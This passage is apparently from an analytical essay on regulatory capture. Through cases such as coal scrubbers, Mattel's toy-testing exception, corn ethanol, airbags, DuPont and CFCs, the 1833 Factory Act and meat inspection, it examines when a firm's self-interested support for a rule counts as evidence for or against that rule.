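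A law that requires tests has to specify who may carry them out. Approved laboratories gain customers. A company that may test its own products saves the fees and sees the results first. If a trade association writes the standard, it can choose one that its members' products already meet. A reader looking for a firm's interest can check how the law defines an approved tester and what exceptions it allows.

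Legislators often exempt existing plants because adding controls to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one, but the exemption also gives the owners of old plants an advantage over newcomers. Readers can recognize this kind of exemption by words such as "new" and "modified", or by a date after which the rule applies. An exemption by size usually helps small firms, so it counts against the suspicion that a large firm shaped the rule to get rid of them. The exact threshold still matters, in AI laws as elsewhere, because it may fall just above the sponsor's size and just below a rival's.

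Finally, a firm may want protection from other laws. Pre-emption, by which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, lets a company follow one set of rules instead of fifty. This saves money, and customers may share in the saving. But pre-emption can also remove stricter state rules, and courts may read it as blocking lawsuits, as they did with the clause that Philip Morris defended in 2000. A limit on liability restricts lawsuits openly, for example by making compliance with the rule a defence in court. To judge such a rule, a reader needs to know what it requires in place of the state laws and lawsuits it removes.

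### Scrubbers and high-sulphur coal

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the coal they burned. A plant could meet the limit by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke, or by burning low-sulphur coal. Much of the low-sulphur coal was in the West, so mines in the East and Midwest, which had most of the high-sulphur coal, stood to lose customers.

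When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, it told the EPA to require a percentage reduction from what the untreated fuel would have emitted, as well as a limit. Suppose the required reduction is 90 percent. A plant that burns western coal emitting 1 pound already meets the limit, but it must now install a scrubber and get down to 0.1. A plant that burns eastern coal emitting 6 pounds can use similar equipment to get down to 0.6. Since both plants need a scrubber, an eastern utility has little reason left to pay to ship coal from the West.

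Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described the history of this clause in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), whose subtitle calls the Act "a Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". In their account, environmental groups wanted scrubbers on every new plant, partly to protect the clean air of the West, and eastern coal producers joined them. The utilities, which would have to pay for the scrubbers, opposed this. Ackerman and Hassler thought plants could have washed the sulphur out of their coal before burning it. Brady (1982), reviewing the book, explained that washing was known to cut emissions by 20 to 40 percent and cost much less than full scrubbing. Ackerman and Hassler concluded that the EPA's decision would cost the public "tens of billions of dollars" to reach goals that cheaper methods could have reached sooner.

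Lowell Smith, who worked at the EPA, and Russell Randle, who had recently left it, disputed this in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, which they wrote in a private capacity. They were replying to an earlier article in which Ackerman and Hassler had made the same case. They said that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly attacked a 1978 proposal that would have made all new plants remove 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide. The final rule of 1979 let plants that burned low-sulphur coal remove less, which allowed them to use dry scrubbers, a new and cheaper design. The table shows the agency's estimates of what utilities would spend on equipment between 1983 and 2000.

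| Rule for new plants | Capital cost, 1983–2000 |
|---|---|
| 1971 limit | $40 billion |
| 1978 proposal, 90 percent removal for all | $82 billion |
| 1979 final rule | $48 billion |

On these figures the final rule cost $8 billion more than the old one, far less than tens of billions, although the table leaves out the cost of running the scrubbers. Smith and Randle also reported that the rule would cut 1995 emissions by 14 percent nationally compared with the 1971 limit. In the industrial Midwest the reduction would be only 3 percent, and even that depended on dry scrubbers being as cheap as the agency expected, when utilities were still building their first three full-scale plants with them. Smith had managed the study that produced the cost figures, so he was an interested witness too. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in April 1981.

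The coal producers' response to another option shows more clearly what they wanted. The EPA had considered dropping the percentage and lowering the limit to about 0.55 pounds. Most plants would still have needed some scrubbing, but they could have combined it with low-sulphur coal in whatever way was cheapest. Coal emitting more than 5.5 pounds could not have met that limit even with 90 percent removal. Like Yandle's bootleggers, the eastern producers cared which version of the rule passed. According to Ackerman and Hassler, they had supported scrubbers in the name of clean air but opposed the lower limit.

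A reader who knows the coal producers' motive therefore has reason to examine the percentage clause, but she can't judge from the motive how much harm the clause did. Smith and Randle noted that, in the agency's analysis, the final rule cost almost the same as a lower limit without a percentage. Emissions under the two options differed by 200,000 tons, less than the model's margin of error. If the analysis is right, the producers got a clause they wanted, but by 1979 the agency had softened it enough to remove most of the waste.

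Another clause probably did more damage. The 1970 Act had exempted existing plants from the national standards for new ones. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal*, Congress believed the cheapest time to add controls was when a plant expanded or changed its processes. But an old plant that could pollute without a scrubber became more valuable as the rules for new plants became stricter. The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke argued in Power Magazine that the exemption gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running decades longer than they otherwise would have. In 1977 Congress required modern controls whenever an owner modified a plant in a way that increased its pollution. NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, an article about Revesz and Lienke's book, says that utilities avoided this requirement through lawsuits and loopholes, and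 that the estimated death toll from these plants' emissions is in the hundreds of thousands.

The utilities gained from this exemption while complaining about scrubbers. Someone who examined only the motives of the rule's supporters would have found the percentage clause but missed the exemption, because the utilities opposed the rule.

### Toy testing and Mattel

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys in the United States, many because of lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Mattel, the country's largest toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price issued six of the recalls, covering more than 2 million toys. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008. It set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and required that independent laboratories test products for children aged 12 and under.

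The law made an exception for a manufacturer's own laboratory if the laboratory was "firewalled", or protected from the company's influence. Kerr (2009), in the Associated Press report *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel*, says that Mattel pushed hard for this provision while Congress was considering the bill. Mattel spent more than $1 million on lobbying on all issues in 2008. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the law, voted 3–0 to approve seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify, and issued no press release. Two months earlier Mattel had agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for violating the lead paint ban.

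The exception did not name Mattel, and any company could apply for it. When CPSC later approved four more laboratories, it explained that a firewalled laboratory must protect consumers at least as well as an independent one would, tell the commission at once if anyone tries to influence or hide its results, and let staff report pressure in confidence. But few toy makers produce enough to justify an accredited laboratory of their own. Two of the four new laboratories belonged to Mattel, bringing its total to nine of the eleven approved.

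Michael Green, who ran the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group in California, told Kerr that the exception gave Mattel a competitive advantage because smaller companies had to pay for outside tests. Mattel replied that having qualified staff next to its production lines let it do more testing than any other toy company. Both statements could be true. A company that tests more often may well make safer toys, but may also be tempted to overlook a bad result. A regulator could find out which effect was larger by sending a sample of the same toys to independent laboratories.

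The heavier burden on small makers came from the testing requirement itself. Laboratories charge by the test, so a $2,000 test adds a fifth of a cent to the cost of each toy when a company makes a million of them, and $20 when it makes a hundred. CPSC's *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, a staff review from 2021, collected examples from small businesses:

- A maker of wooden toys with about 1,000 products had expected in 2008 to pay $1 million for each round of testing. By testing shared parts once, which the commission later allowed, it reduced this to about $50,000. It still stopped making many products that sold in small numbers because the tests cost too much.
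- An importer faced a $2,350 bill to test a handmade German doll, which made the doll uneconomic to import.
- Some people working from home said that tests costing $100 to $300 would often take more than 30 percent of their yearly revenue.

The commission's staff treat a cost above 1 percent of revenue as potentially significant. Even a $200 yearly test exceeds that threshold if the maker of a $25 toy sells fewer than 800 a year.

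Congress partly corrected this in August 2011 with *Public Law 112–28*. The law required the commission to find cheaper ways to check the products of very small manufacturers, or to exempt them from outside testing if there were none. A manufacturer qualified if it had no more than $1 million in yearly revenue and had made no more than 7,500 units of the product in the previous year. Congress counted the revenue of affiliated companies toward the limit and made it illegal to split production into small batches to escape testing. The relief for small manufacturers did not cover cribs and similar nursery products or certain other tests, including those for pacifiers and for small parts that a young child might choke on. The law also freed ordinary books from outside testing and exempted most used children's goods from the lead limits.

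About 2,300 businesses registered as small-batch manufacturers in 2019. Many others count as small under the usual federal definition but earn too much to qualify, and the staff review found that testing was still a significant burden for many of them.

A reader in 2008 who considered Mattel's motive would have checked the definition of an approved laboratory and found the firewall exception. She would have found the cost to small makers only if she had also checked for flat costs. Mattel gained from that cost too, but Congress had just seen dozens of recalls and had its own reasons to want tests. Even if Congress had refused to let Mattel use its own laboratories, the wooden-toy maker would still have faced a $1 million bill.

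### Corn ethanol and its public reason

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel companies to blend a set quantity of biofuel, such as corn ethanol, into the fuel they sell. Congress created it in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. Part of its public rationale was that biofuels would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Conventional biofuels such as corn ethanol had to produce at least 20 percent lower emissions than gasoline, counted from field to exhaust pipe. Congress applied this requirement only to plants whose construction began after the 2007 law. The EPA projected that corn ethanol would narrowly meet it by 2022.

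Corn growers and distillers gain from a guaranteed market whether or not ethanol lowers emissions, so their support, like Firm A's, was no evidence of ethanol's effect on the climate. But it was a reason to ask why the law required a quantity of fuel instead of a reduction in emissions, and what land farmers would plough up to grow the corn.

In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) compared what happened between 2008 and 2016 with an estimate of what would have happened under the smaller 2005 mandate. They estimated that the expansion raised corn prices by about 30 percent (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 70 percent). Farmers responded by planting 8.7 percent more corn and keeping 2.4 percent more land in crops. Ploughing up grassland releases carbon from the soil, and growing more corn takes more fertilizer, which gives off nitrous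 oxide, a greenhouse gas.

Lark and colleagues took three existing estimates for ethanol and replaced the figure each had used for land in the United States with their own figure for these emissions. The table compares ethanol's emissions with gasoline's before and after the change.

| Source of the original estimate | Original | With the new figure for US land |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, projection for 2022 | 21 percent lower | 24 percent higher |
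| California's fuel programme, 2019 | 24 percent lower | 12.5 percent higher |
| Argonne National Laboratory, 2020 | 42 percent lower | 3 percent lower |

People often quote only the 24 percent figure. All three revised estimates miss the 20 percent target, but in the last one ethanol is still slightly better than gasoline. Lark and colleagues recommended redoing the whole calculation, because they had replaced only part of each estimate.

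The Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, published a *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* on the day Lark and colleagues' study appeared, and noted in its first sentence that the National Wildlife Federation had funded the work. Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), a group from universities, Argonne and private firms, argued that the study had overestimated the emissions. In a published reply, Lark and his co-authors said those conclusions were unsupported and rested on misunderstandings of the method.

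The US Department of Agriculture made the most detailed criticism in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). Much of the land had been in the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep land out of crops for 10 to 15 years. The department reasoned that ploughing such land cannot release more carbon than the soil stored while it was in the programme. To lose as much as Lark and colleagues estimated, the soil would have had to store 4.85 tons of carbon dioxide per acre every year for 15 years, whereas the department's own model uses about 0.4 tons. Even if all the land had been out of crops for 30 years, the soil would have had to store 2.42 tons per acre each year. The department also objected that oil prices and the ban on a rival fuel additive had increased demand for ethanol, so the mandate could not be responsible for all of the increase.

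The department exists partly to help farmers, some of the other critics work at the laboratory whose estimate was most favourable to ethanol, and the wildlife charity had an interest as well. These interests don't help much in settling a disagreement about soil. It is more useful to see what happens if the department is right. If the study's estimate of soil carbon loss is ten times too high but its estimate for fertilizer is correct, corn ethanol would be about 4 percent better than gasoline on the EPA's original figures, which still fails the 20 percent test, and about 32 percent better on Argonne's, which passes easily.

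The EPA's projection is fragile partly because it assumed that changes in American land use would slightly reduce emissions. If the agency had assumed no effect, ethanol's projected emissions would have been about 17 percent lower than gasoline's, which falls short of the target. The rule's climate case therefore depended on a small assumption about land, and checking that assumption did not require knowing a corn grower's motives.

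### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thought that scholars were far too quick to claim that a firm had captured a regulator or legislature. By his standard, finding one of these devices in a bill, and a firm that gains from it, is not enough to prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss, he wrote that anyone making the claim must define the public interest specifically enough that evidence could prove them wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry intended this change and acted to bring it about, in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

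The scrubber case comes closest to meeting the standard. Ackerman and Hassler defined the public interest as clean air at the lowest cost, a definition others could test using data on costs and emissions. Eastern coal producers worked for the percentage clause and against a lower limit. But environmental groups also wanted scrubbers, so Congress might have written the clause without the producers. Smith and Randle's figures also suggest that the final rule was only slightly worse than the alternative.

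Mattel clearly intended to get the firewall exception and worked for it. But nobody in the dispute showed that its laboratories tested toys less well than independent ones, so the accusation fails because it does not establish that policy moved away from the public interest. The evidence on ethanol bears on a different part of the standard. Lark and colleagues provided evidence that the mandate does not serve its climate purpose, but soil carbon measurements cannot show who got the mandate through Congress or why.

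Carpenter and Moss also distinguished weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, an industry's influence makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule at all. Proof that coal producers shaped the 1977 amendments may show only weak capture, since emissions from new plants dropped under the 1979 rule. The remedy would then be to amend the percentage clause and keep the limit.

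Motive alone does not meet Carpenter's standard because it shows only intent. Philip Morris had a motive, yet the 2009 Act was stricter than the bills the company had favoured in 2001. A rule that favoured large companies hurt small toy makers, but Congress had its own reasons for writing it. A critic who knows only what a firm wanted cannot tell either case from one in which the firm got its way at the public's expense.

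## Self-interested backing for rules that served the public

Firms have also campaigned for rules that benefited both them and the public. American car insurers went to court to save a rule that led to airbags. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support a treaty against them. Some economists think that owners of steam-powered mills were behind the English Factory Act of 1833, which limited child labour, and that large meat packers shaped federal meat inspection in the United States. For each rule we can ask who backed it, what they gained, what critics said about their motives, what the rule did, and what someone judging by motive alone would have got wrong. The answers are best supported for airbags and least certain for meat inspection.

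### Insurers and airbags

American cars had seat belts by the late 1960s, but few people wore them. When federal researchers observed drivers in 19 cities in 1982, only 11 percent were belted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore favoured passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. These were either airbags or automatic belts, which attach to the door and close around the occupant. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit one or the other in new cars from the 1982 model year, starting with large cars. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

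NHTSA's rule assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers intended to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of them, and owners could permanently detach most of these belts. Raymond Peck, whom President Reagan had just appointed to run the agency, concluded that the rule might achieve very little for its cost of about $1 billion a year, and he cancelled it.

State Farm, a large car insurer, went to court to restore the rule. Albaum (2005) reports in *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, that the company's general counsel persuaded its chief executive by arguing that the rule would benefit public health and, as a result, save State Farm money. Insurers pay for crash injuries, so they gain when crashes hurt fewer people. They gain most in the first few years, because premiums take time to fall after claims do.

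A financial interest doesn't explain which insurer sued. Allstate had the same interest and had argued for airbags for nearly a decade, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration's decision. Wiley (2014) writes in *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior* that insurers first joined carmakers in promoting driver education, until injury researchers convinced them that better vehicle design would save more lives and money. Insurers therefore resemble Firm B, whose support is good evidence for a rule because it gains only when the public does.

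The Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market critic of the airbag rule, pointed out that airbags would save insurers millions of dollars in claims. Those savings count in the rule's favour, because insurers would get them only if airbags prevented injuries.

Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that supported airbags and sat for 18 years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which paid for his study. He discloses this in his foreword and does not claim to be neutral, so his account of the carmakers deserves some caution. But he had no obvious motive to invent a financial reason for State Farm's lawsuit.

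State Farm won *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) in the U.S. Supreme Court. All nine justices agreed that when NHTSA decided detachable belts were useless, it should have considered requiring airbags, since it still believed they worked. The government issued a new passive restraint rule in 1984 and phased it in from 1986. Carmakers increasingly chose airbags as they found that buyers wanted them, and in 1991 Congress required them in the front of all new cars by September 1997.

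NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017, less than a quarter of the number it had forecast in 1977. Science Serving Society, a website critical of the mandate, argues that deaths among drivers and front passengers hardly changed between 1994 and 2002, while the share of drivers with airbags rose from 13 to 60 percent. This comparison makes airbags look less effective than they were, because Americans drove about a fifth more miles in 2002 than in 1994. Seat belts explain much of the shortfall from the 1977 forecast, which was made when most people rode unbelted. Belts saved an estimated 14,955 lives in 2017, including many that an airbag might otherwise have saved.

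Airbags also killed people, most of them children. NHTSA counted more than 290 deaths caused by inflating airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Lomasky (2010), in *Sudden Impact*, grants that airbags save far more people than they kill, but objects that the deaths are not randomly distributed. The typical victim was an infant or toddler in the front seat, either unbuckled or in a child carrier that put the child's head close to the bag.

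In May 1970, Ford's chief body engineer told a conference that tests the previous year had shown that an inflating airbag might kill a child standing close to it. Ford was still worried in 1984, when it agreed to build cars with airbags for the government and put them only on the driver's side.

Carmakers had an interest too, because they expected to pay for airbags that customers did not want. General Motors had planned to sell 100,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and sold about 10,000. By the time of the lawsuit, a legislator could easily have dismissed anything carmakers said about airbags as an excuse to save money. She would have been right about their interest, but by dismissing both carmakers and insurers as self-interested she would have missed the rule's worst fault and its main benefit.

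She could have learned about both from test results. Predicting how drivers would behave once they had airbags was harder. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Air Bag Peril* summarises a 1995 study that found more injury claims from cars with airbags, possibly because their drivers took more risks. Injury claims can also rise because people survive crashes that would have killed them, so the study does not show that airbags made driving more dangerous overall.

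### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and make insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and break down ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but warned that restrictions would endanger 200,000 jobs and industries worth $8 billion a year.

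DuPont's critics did not take the promise seriously. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace account of the company's conduct, quotes DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 percent loss of ozone, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to resist further limits.

In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs, and a year later it supported the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required countries to cut production by half. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) drew on help from DuPont officials to examine why the company changed its mind.

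#### What DuPont stood to gain

CFCs had become barely profitable. The United States had banned them from most aerosols in the 1970s, leaving American producers with excess capacity, and for over a decade prices rose no faster than inflation. DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but these cost more to make, and customers would not switch while CFCs were on sale. In 1986 the industry expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Only a few large chemical companies could produce them, so there would be less competition. Government action could therefore make the business lucrative.

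DuPont also had a defensive reason to support a treaty. Its environmental manager and the head of the industry alliance thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would probably be milder than an American law and would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week the company decided to stop producing CFCs. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect decided in 1986, when it turned towards substitutes, so what executives discussed in one week of 1988 shows little about their reasons.

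The history allows a rough version of the test that removes one motive at a time. In the early 1980s a ban would have created a market for substitutes. But scientists had lowered their estimates of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, the Reagan administration had little interest in regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The prospect of profit was therefore not enough by itself. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists modelled growing CFC production and concluded that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

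A scientific warning alone had not persuaded DuPont to act in 1980. By 1986 the company faced new measurements, a likely American law and a commercial opportunity all at once, and the record cannot show whether it would have acted without any one of them. Some observers suspected that DuPont acted because its patents were expiring, which its officials denied. Scholars also disagree about how much companies influenced the Montreal Protocol. Falkner (2005) describes this as a central question in the study of the treaty, and other historians argue that the treaty would have failed without strong public pressure.

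#### The treaty's results

DuPont got less than it had hoped for. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs, scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute, and limited several others that also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. Electronics firms, which had been among the most profitable customers, learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip cleaning them.

The public got much more than governments had promised in 1987. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely. Since then, countries have ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the chemicals the treaty controls. In 2022 the United Nations' scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. In an earlier simulation by NASA scientists of a world without the treaty, two-thirds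 of the ozone layer disappeared by 2065.

Rival producers in Europe distrusted DuPont's change of position because they feared it had made a breakthrough in substitutes. It had not, though they were right that it saw a commercial opportunity. Rejecting the treaty because of that suspicion would have been a disastrous mistake. But it would also have been wrong to take DuPont's support as proof that its proposals were adequate. In 1987 the company said that the science justified a limit on CFCs but no immediate cut, and it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. DuPont's commercial interest affected the timetable it proposed more than the aim it supported.

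Farmers who used methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, had no equally cheap replacement. American growers won exemptions from the Montreal Protocol for years after its 2005 deadline. Since the evidence of harm from methyl bromide was also good, this delay suggests that the profit in substitutes sped up the end of CFCs.

#### The 2020 law on the replacements

The substitutes DuPont developed included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Maxwell and Briscoe noted in 1997 that some car industry executives already doubted whether one of these HFCs would be acceptable for long. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85 percent cut in the production and consumption of HFCs by 2036.

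Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, supported the law, as did its competitor Honeywell, air conditioner manufacturers and several environmental groups. Both chemical companies had invested in newer refrigerants that cause much less warming. Free-market critics objected that the law would raise the cost of repairing air conditioners and enrich the patent holders.

The critics are right about who would gain from the law, and Chemours and Honeywell would have gained even if HFCs had been harmless. But scientists had established, without relying on either company, that HFCs trap heat. Legislators still had to decide whether the reduction in warming was worth the higher prices. Most of the benefit will come in later decades, so it is too early to compare the law's results with those of the Montreal Protocol.

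### Steam mills and the Factory Act

The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under 9 from working in most British textile mills. It limited those aged 9 to 12 to 48 hours a week and those aged 13 to 17 to 69 hours, banned night work for both groups and created a small staff of inspectors. Humanitarians such as Lord Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury, who led a campaign for a ten-hour day, usually get the credit. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* adds that even mill owners were starting to speak up for better conditions.

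The economist Howard Marvel offered a less flattering explanation of why mill owners might have done so. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), he argued that the Act benefited owners of large steam-powered mills by burdening competitors who relied on water power. Steam mills could run the same hours every day, but water mills stopped when the stream ran low or flooded, and their owners made up the lost time by working everyone longer when the water returned. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, says that some of the worst treatment of children came from this irregular work, because children had to keep pace with the men. It also says that people still regarded water power as cheaper than steam in 1833, so steam mills had serious competition.

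Suppose a water mill works 39 hours in a dry week and 99 in the next, for the same 138-hour total as a steam mill that works 69 hours each week. If nobody under 18 may work more than 69 hours a week, and the mills cannot run without them, the water mill can run for only 108 hours and loses more than a fifth of its output. The steam mill loses nothing and may even gain, because cloth becomes scarcer and its price rises. The Act let mills make up time lost to drought or flood, but only a little at a time, which would have reduced this loss without removing it. Town mills could also hire a second set of children to work in relays, while a remote water mill might struggle to find them.

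#### Whether the mill owners were responsible

Marvel's account explains who gained from the Act, but other groups also had reasons to want it. Adult mill workers campaigned for shorter hours for children partly because adults could not work the machines without them, so limiting children's hours might also shorten the adults' hours. In 1984 the economists Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison proposed that skilled men wanted factory laws to reduce competition from women and children. The Peel Web, a site on British political history, treats the dispute as part of a larger conflict between landowners, who wanted factory reform, and mill owners, who wanted to repeal the tariffs on imported grain that kept landowners' rents high. Some of the campaign's backers were established factory owners who faced competition from newer ones, which fits Marvel's theory, but they were also Tories and churchmen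 whose political and religious loyalties gave them further reason to support it.

The details of the Act fit Marvel's theory better than its origins do. The campaigners wanted a ten-hour day for everyone under 18, which would have forced steam mills to shut down earlier too. Parliament passed a compromise that let teenagers work 12 hours a day, which bitterly disappointed the campaigners. Steam-mill owners could accept that version. However, a government that merely wanted to avoid disrupting the country's largest industry might have chosen the same compromise, so the commercial motive is plausible but unproven.

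#### What the Act achieved

The recorded number of children under 13 working in the mills fell sharply within a few years of the Act, although part of the fall was false because parents and employers passed off younger children as 13. Clark Nardinelli, an economic historian, argued in 1980 that the Act sped up a decline in child labour that rising family incomes and changes in machinery would have caused anyway. If so, the Act helped a generation of children but was not the main reason child labour disappeared from the mills.

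The inspectors' work also had lasting effects. Martin writes in *Leonard Horner*, a portrait of the best-known inspector, that the inspectors made a success of the experiment without causing the economic ruin opponents had predicted. Parliament later extended the rules to other industries, and by the end of the century they covered women and children in all the main branches of manufacturing.

The Act may have been partly a trick by steam owners to ruin country mills, but their interest was not the whole case for it. It cost water mills money by stopping long and irregular hours that were hard on the children who worked them. Legislators also had evidence from people other than the campaigners. After manufacturers complained that a parliamentary committee on child labour was one-sided, the government appointed a royal commission, which also concluded that children needed protection.

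### Meat packers and federal inspection

Historians disagree about whose interests the American meat inspection laws served. In the 1880s a few large Chicago meatpackers began shipping refrigerated beef by rail to cities across the country. Their beef was cheaper than that of local slaughterhouses, which lost customers. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces both the 1891 inspection law and the antitrust legislation of the period partly to worries about these packers. Local slaughterhouses wanted protection from the packers, and farmers feared having only a few buyers for their cattle.

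Public health was a weak reason for the 1891 law, according to Libecap. Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* quotes his finding that the historical record shows neither widespread disease in cattle nor a serious health problem from eating beef. Allegations of diseased meat could still badly hurt the packers at home and in Europe, where several governments had barred American pork. A federal stamp would help answer those allegations. Germany lifted its ban within months of the law. The law may have appealed both to local butchers, who hoped inspection would hurt the Chicago packers, and to the packers, who hoped it would reassure their customers.

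In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago meatpacking plants, and investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of what he wrote. Congress then required federal inspection of plants that sold meat across state lines, covering both their sanitation and the animals before and after slaughter. One proposal would have charged the packers for inspection, but the final law charged taxpayers. Sinclair later complained that the public was paying for a system that benefited the packers.

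The economist Patrick Newman agrees that the large meatpackers benefited. He argues that they received more publicly funded inspection than small firms did, and that the 1906 law also imposed costs that drove smaller competitors out of business. The historian Gabriel Kolko had earlier presented the packers as willing supporters of regulation, but Newman thinks they mostly reacted to threats from rival businesses, reformers and others, and lobbied to turn hostile proposals into ones they could profit from. Mises Wire describes another account, by the economist Murray Rothbard, in which the inspectors themselves pressed for inspection for reasons unrelated to food quality.

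These accounts are not equally well supported. Each attributes the law to a different self-interested group, and some motives fit more than one account. A big packer that expected a harsh law would lobby for a mild one in much the same way as a packer that had wanted a law all along.

Newman concludes that the laws raised prices and came at the public's expense. He is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which opposes most regulation and also published the wiki and the Mises Wire article. That is a reason to check their figures, but not to assume they are wrong. Defenders of the laws also lack good figures. Inspectors in 1906 relied on sight, touch and smell, so they could condemn visibly sick animals and dirty plants but could not detect most dangerous bacteria. It is hard to say how many illnesses they prevented. Meat inspection, at least in its 1891 form, may therefore not belong among the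 rules that served the public.

People who judged the 1906 law by motive alone could easily make two mistakes. Someone who thought it punished the beef trust might have approved of it without asking who would pay, even though the text of the law specified this. Someone who thought the trust had written it might have concluded that the plants were clean, but the investigators' report showed that they were not.

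### Companies that want stricter rules for their own products

Like DuPont, some pesticide companies have supported rules that restricted their own products. In research for *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), Princeton political scientist Rebecca Perlman tracked changes to American pesticide standards over two decades, including the limits on how much of each pesticide may remain on food. She found that companies sometimes lobbied for stricter standards on their own less profitable products.

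A company can profit from a stricter limit on its own chemical once the patent has expired and other companies can sell cheap copies. Suppose farmers use an old weedkiller on a million acres. The company that invented it supplies 300,000 of them and earns $1 an acre, and generic makers supply the rest. The company also sells a new, patented weedkiller on which it earns $6 an acre. If a stricter limit drives the old product off the market, the company loses $300,000. But if farmers switch only 100,000 of the million acres to its new product, it gains $600,000, and its generic competitors lose everything they earned from the old one.

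A company that wants its own product restricted needs information, because regulators will not restrict a chemical without a reason. A pesticide's developer usually knows the most about its hazards and can decide when to reveal them. Perlman built a formal model of when firms will seek stricter standards on their own products and how they can use scientific information to get them. She also reviewed testimony to Congress and found that innovative companies had historically asked for general rules that appeared to protect the public but made it easier to eliminate generic competition. In a 2019 release from the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, she said that scholars had concentrated on how companies capture compliant regulators and needed to know more about how companies use information itself.

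Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* reports that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes in pesticide limits, even after the analysis allowed for each pesticide's chief safety characteristics. So the standards did not depend only on the hazards. This could mean that regulators were too strict with some older pesticides or too lenient with some newer ones, but the result cannot show which.

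Perlman's study weakens a common reason for trusting a company that reports a danger in its own product. Such a report seems to go against the firm's interest, and Bentham thought that testimony of this kind deserved the most credit, but the firm may no longer want the product. The danger may still be real, and the public is better off knowing about it, but the public doesn't learn whether the company's profitable new product has a similar danger. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring the same tests on the replacement before they restrict the original. That would have been useful advice when DuPont proposed to replace CFCs with chemicals that warmed the climate.

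### Profit from the change that helped the public

In the clearer successes, the firm profited from the same change that helped the public. Insurers saved money because fewer people were hurt, DuPont sold substitutes because people stopped using CFCs, and steam mills gained because children in water mills worked shorter hours. By contrast, corn growers can sell ethanol whether or not it reduces emissions. Eastern coal mines gained from a rule that made low-sulphur coal less attractive, and Mattel gained most from the testing law's flat costs where they hurt small toy makers.

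The successful rules also had supporting evidence that did not come from the firms that would profit. That evidence matters because most of those firms would have gained even if the rules had done no good.

| Who gained | How they gained | Would they have gained if the rule had been useless? | Evidence of harm from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurers | Fewer injury claims | No | Federal crash data and tests |
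| DuPont | Sales of costlier substitutes | Yes | Measurements of ozone over Antarctica |
| Steam-mill owners | Lost output at water mills | Yes | Royal commission on child labour |
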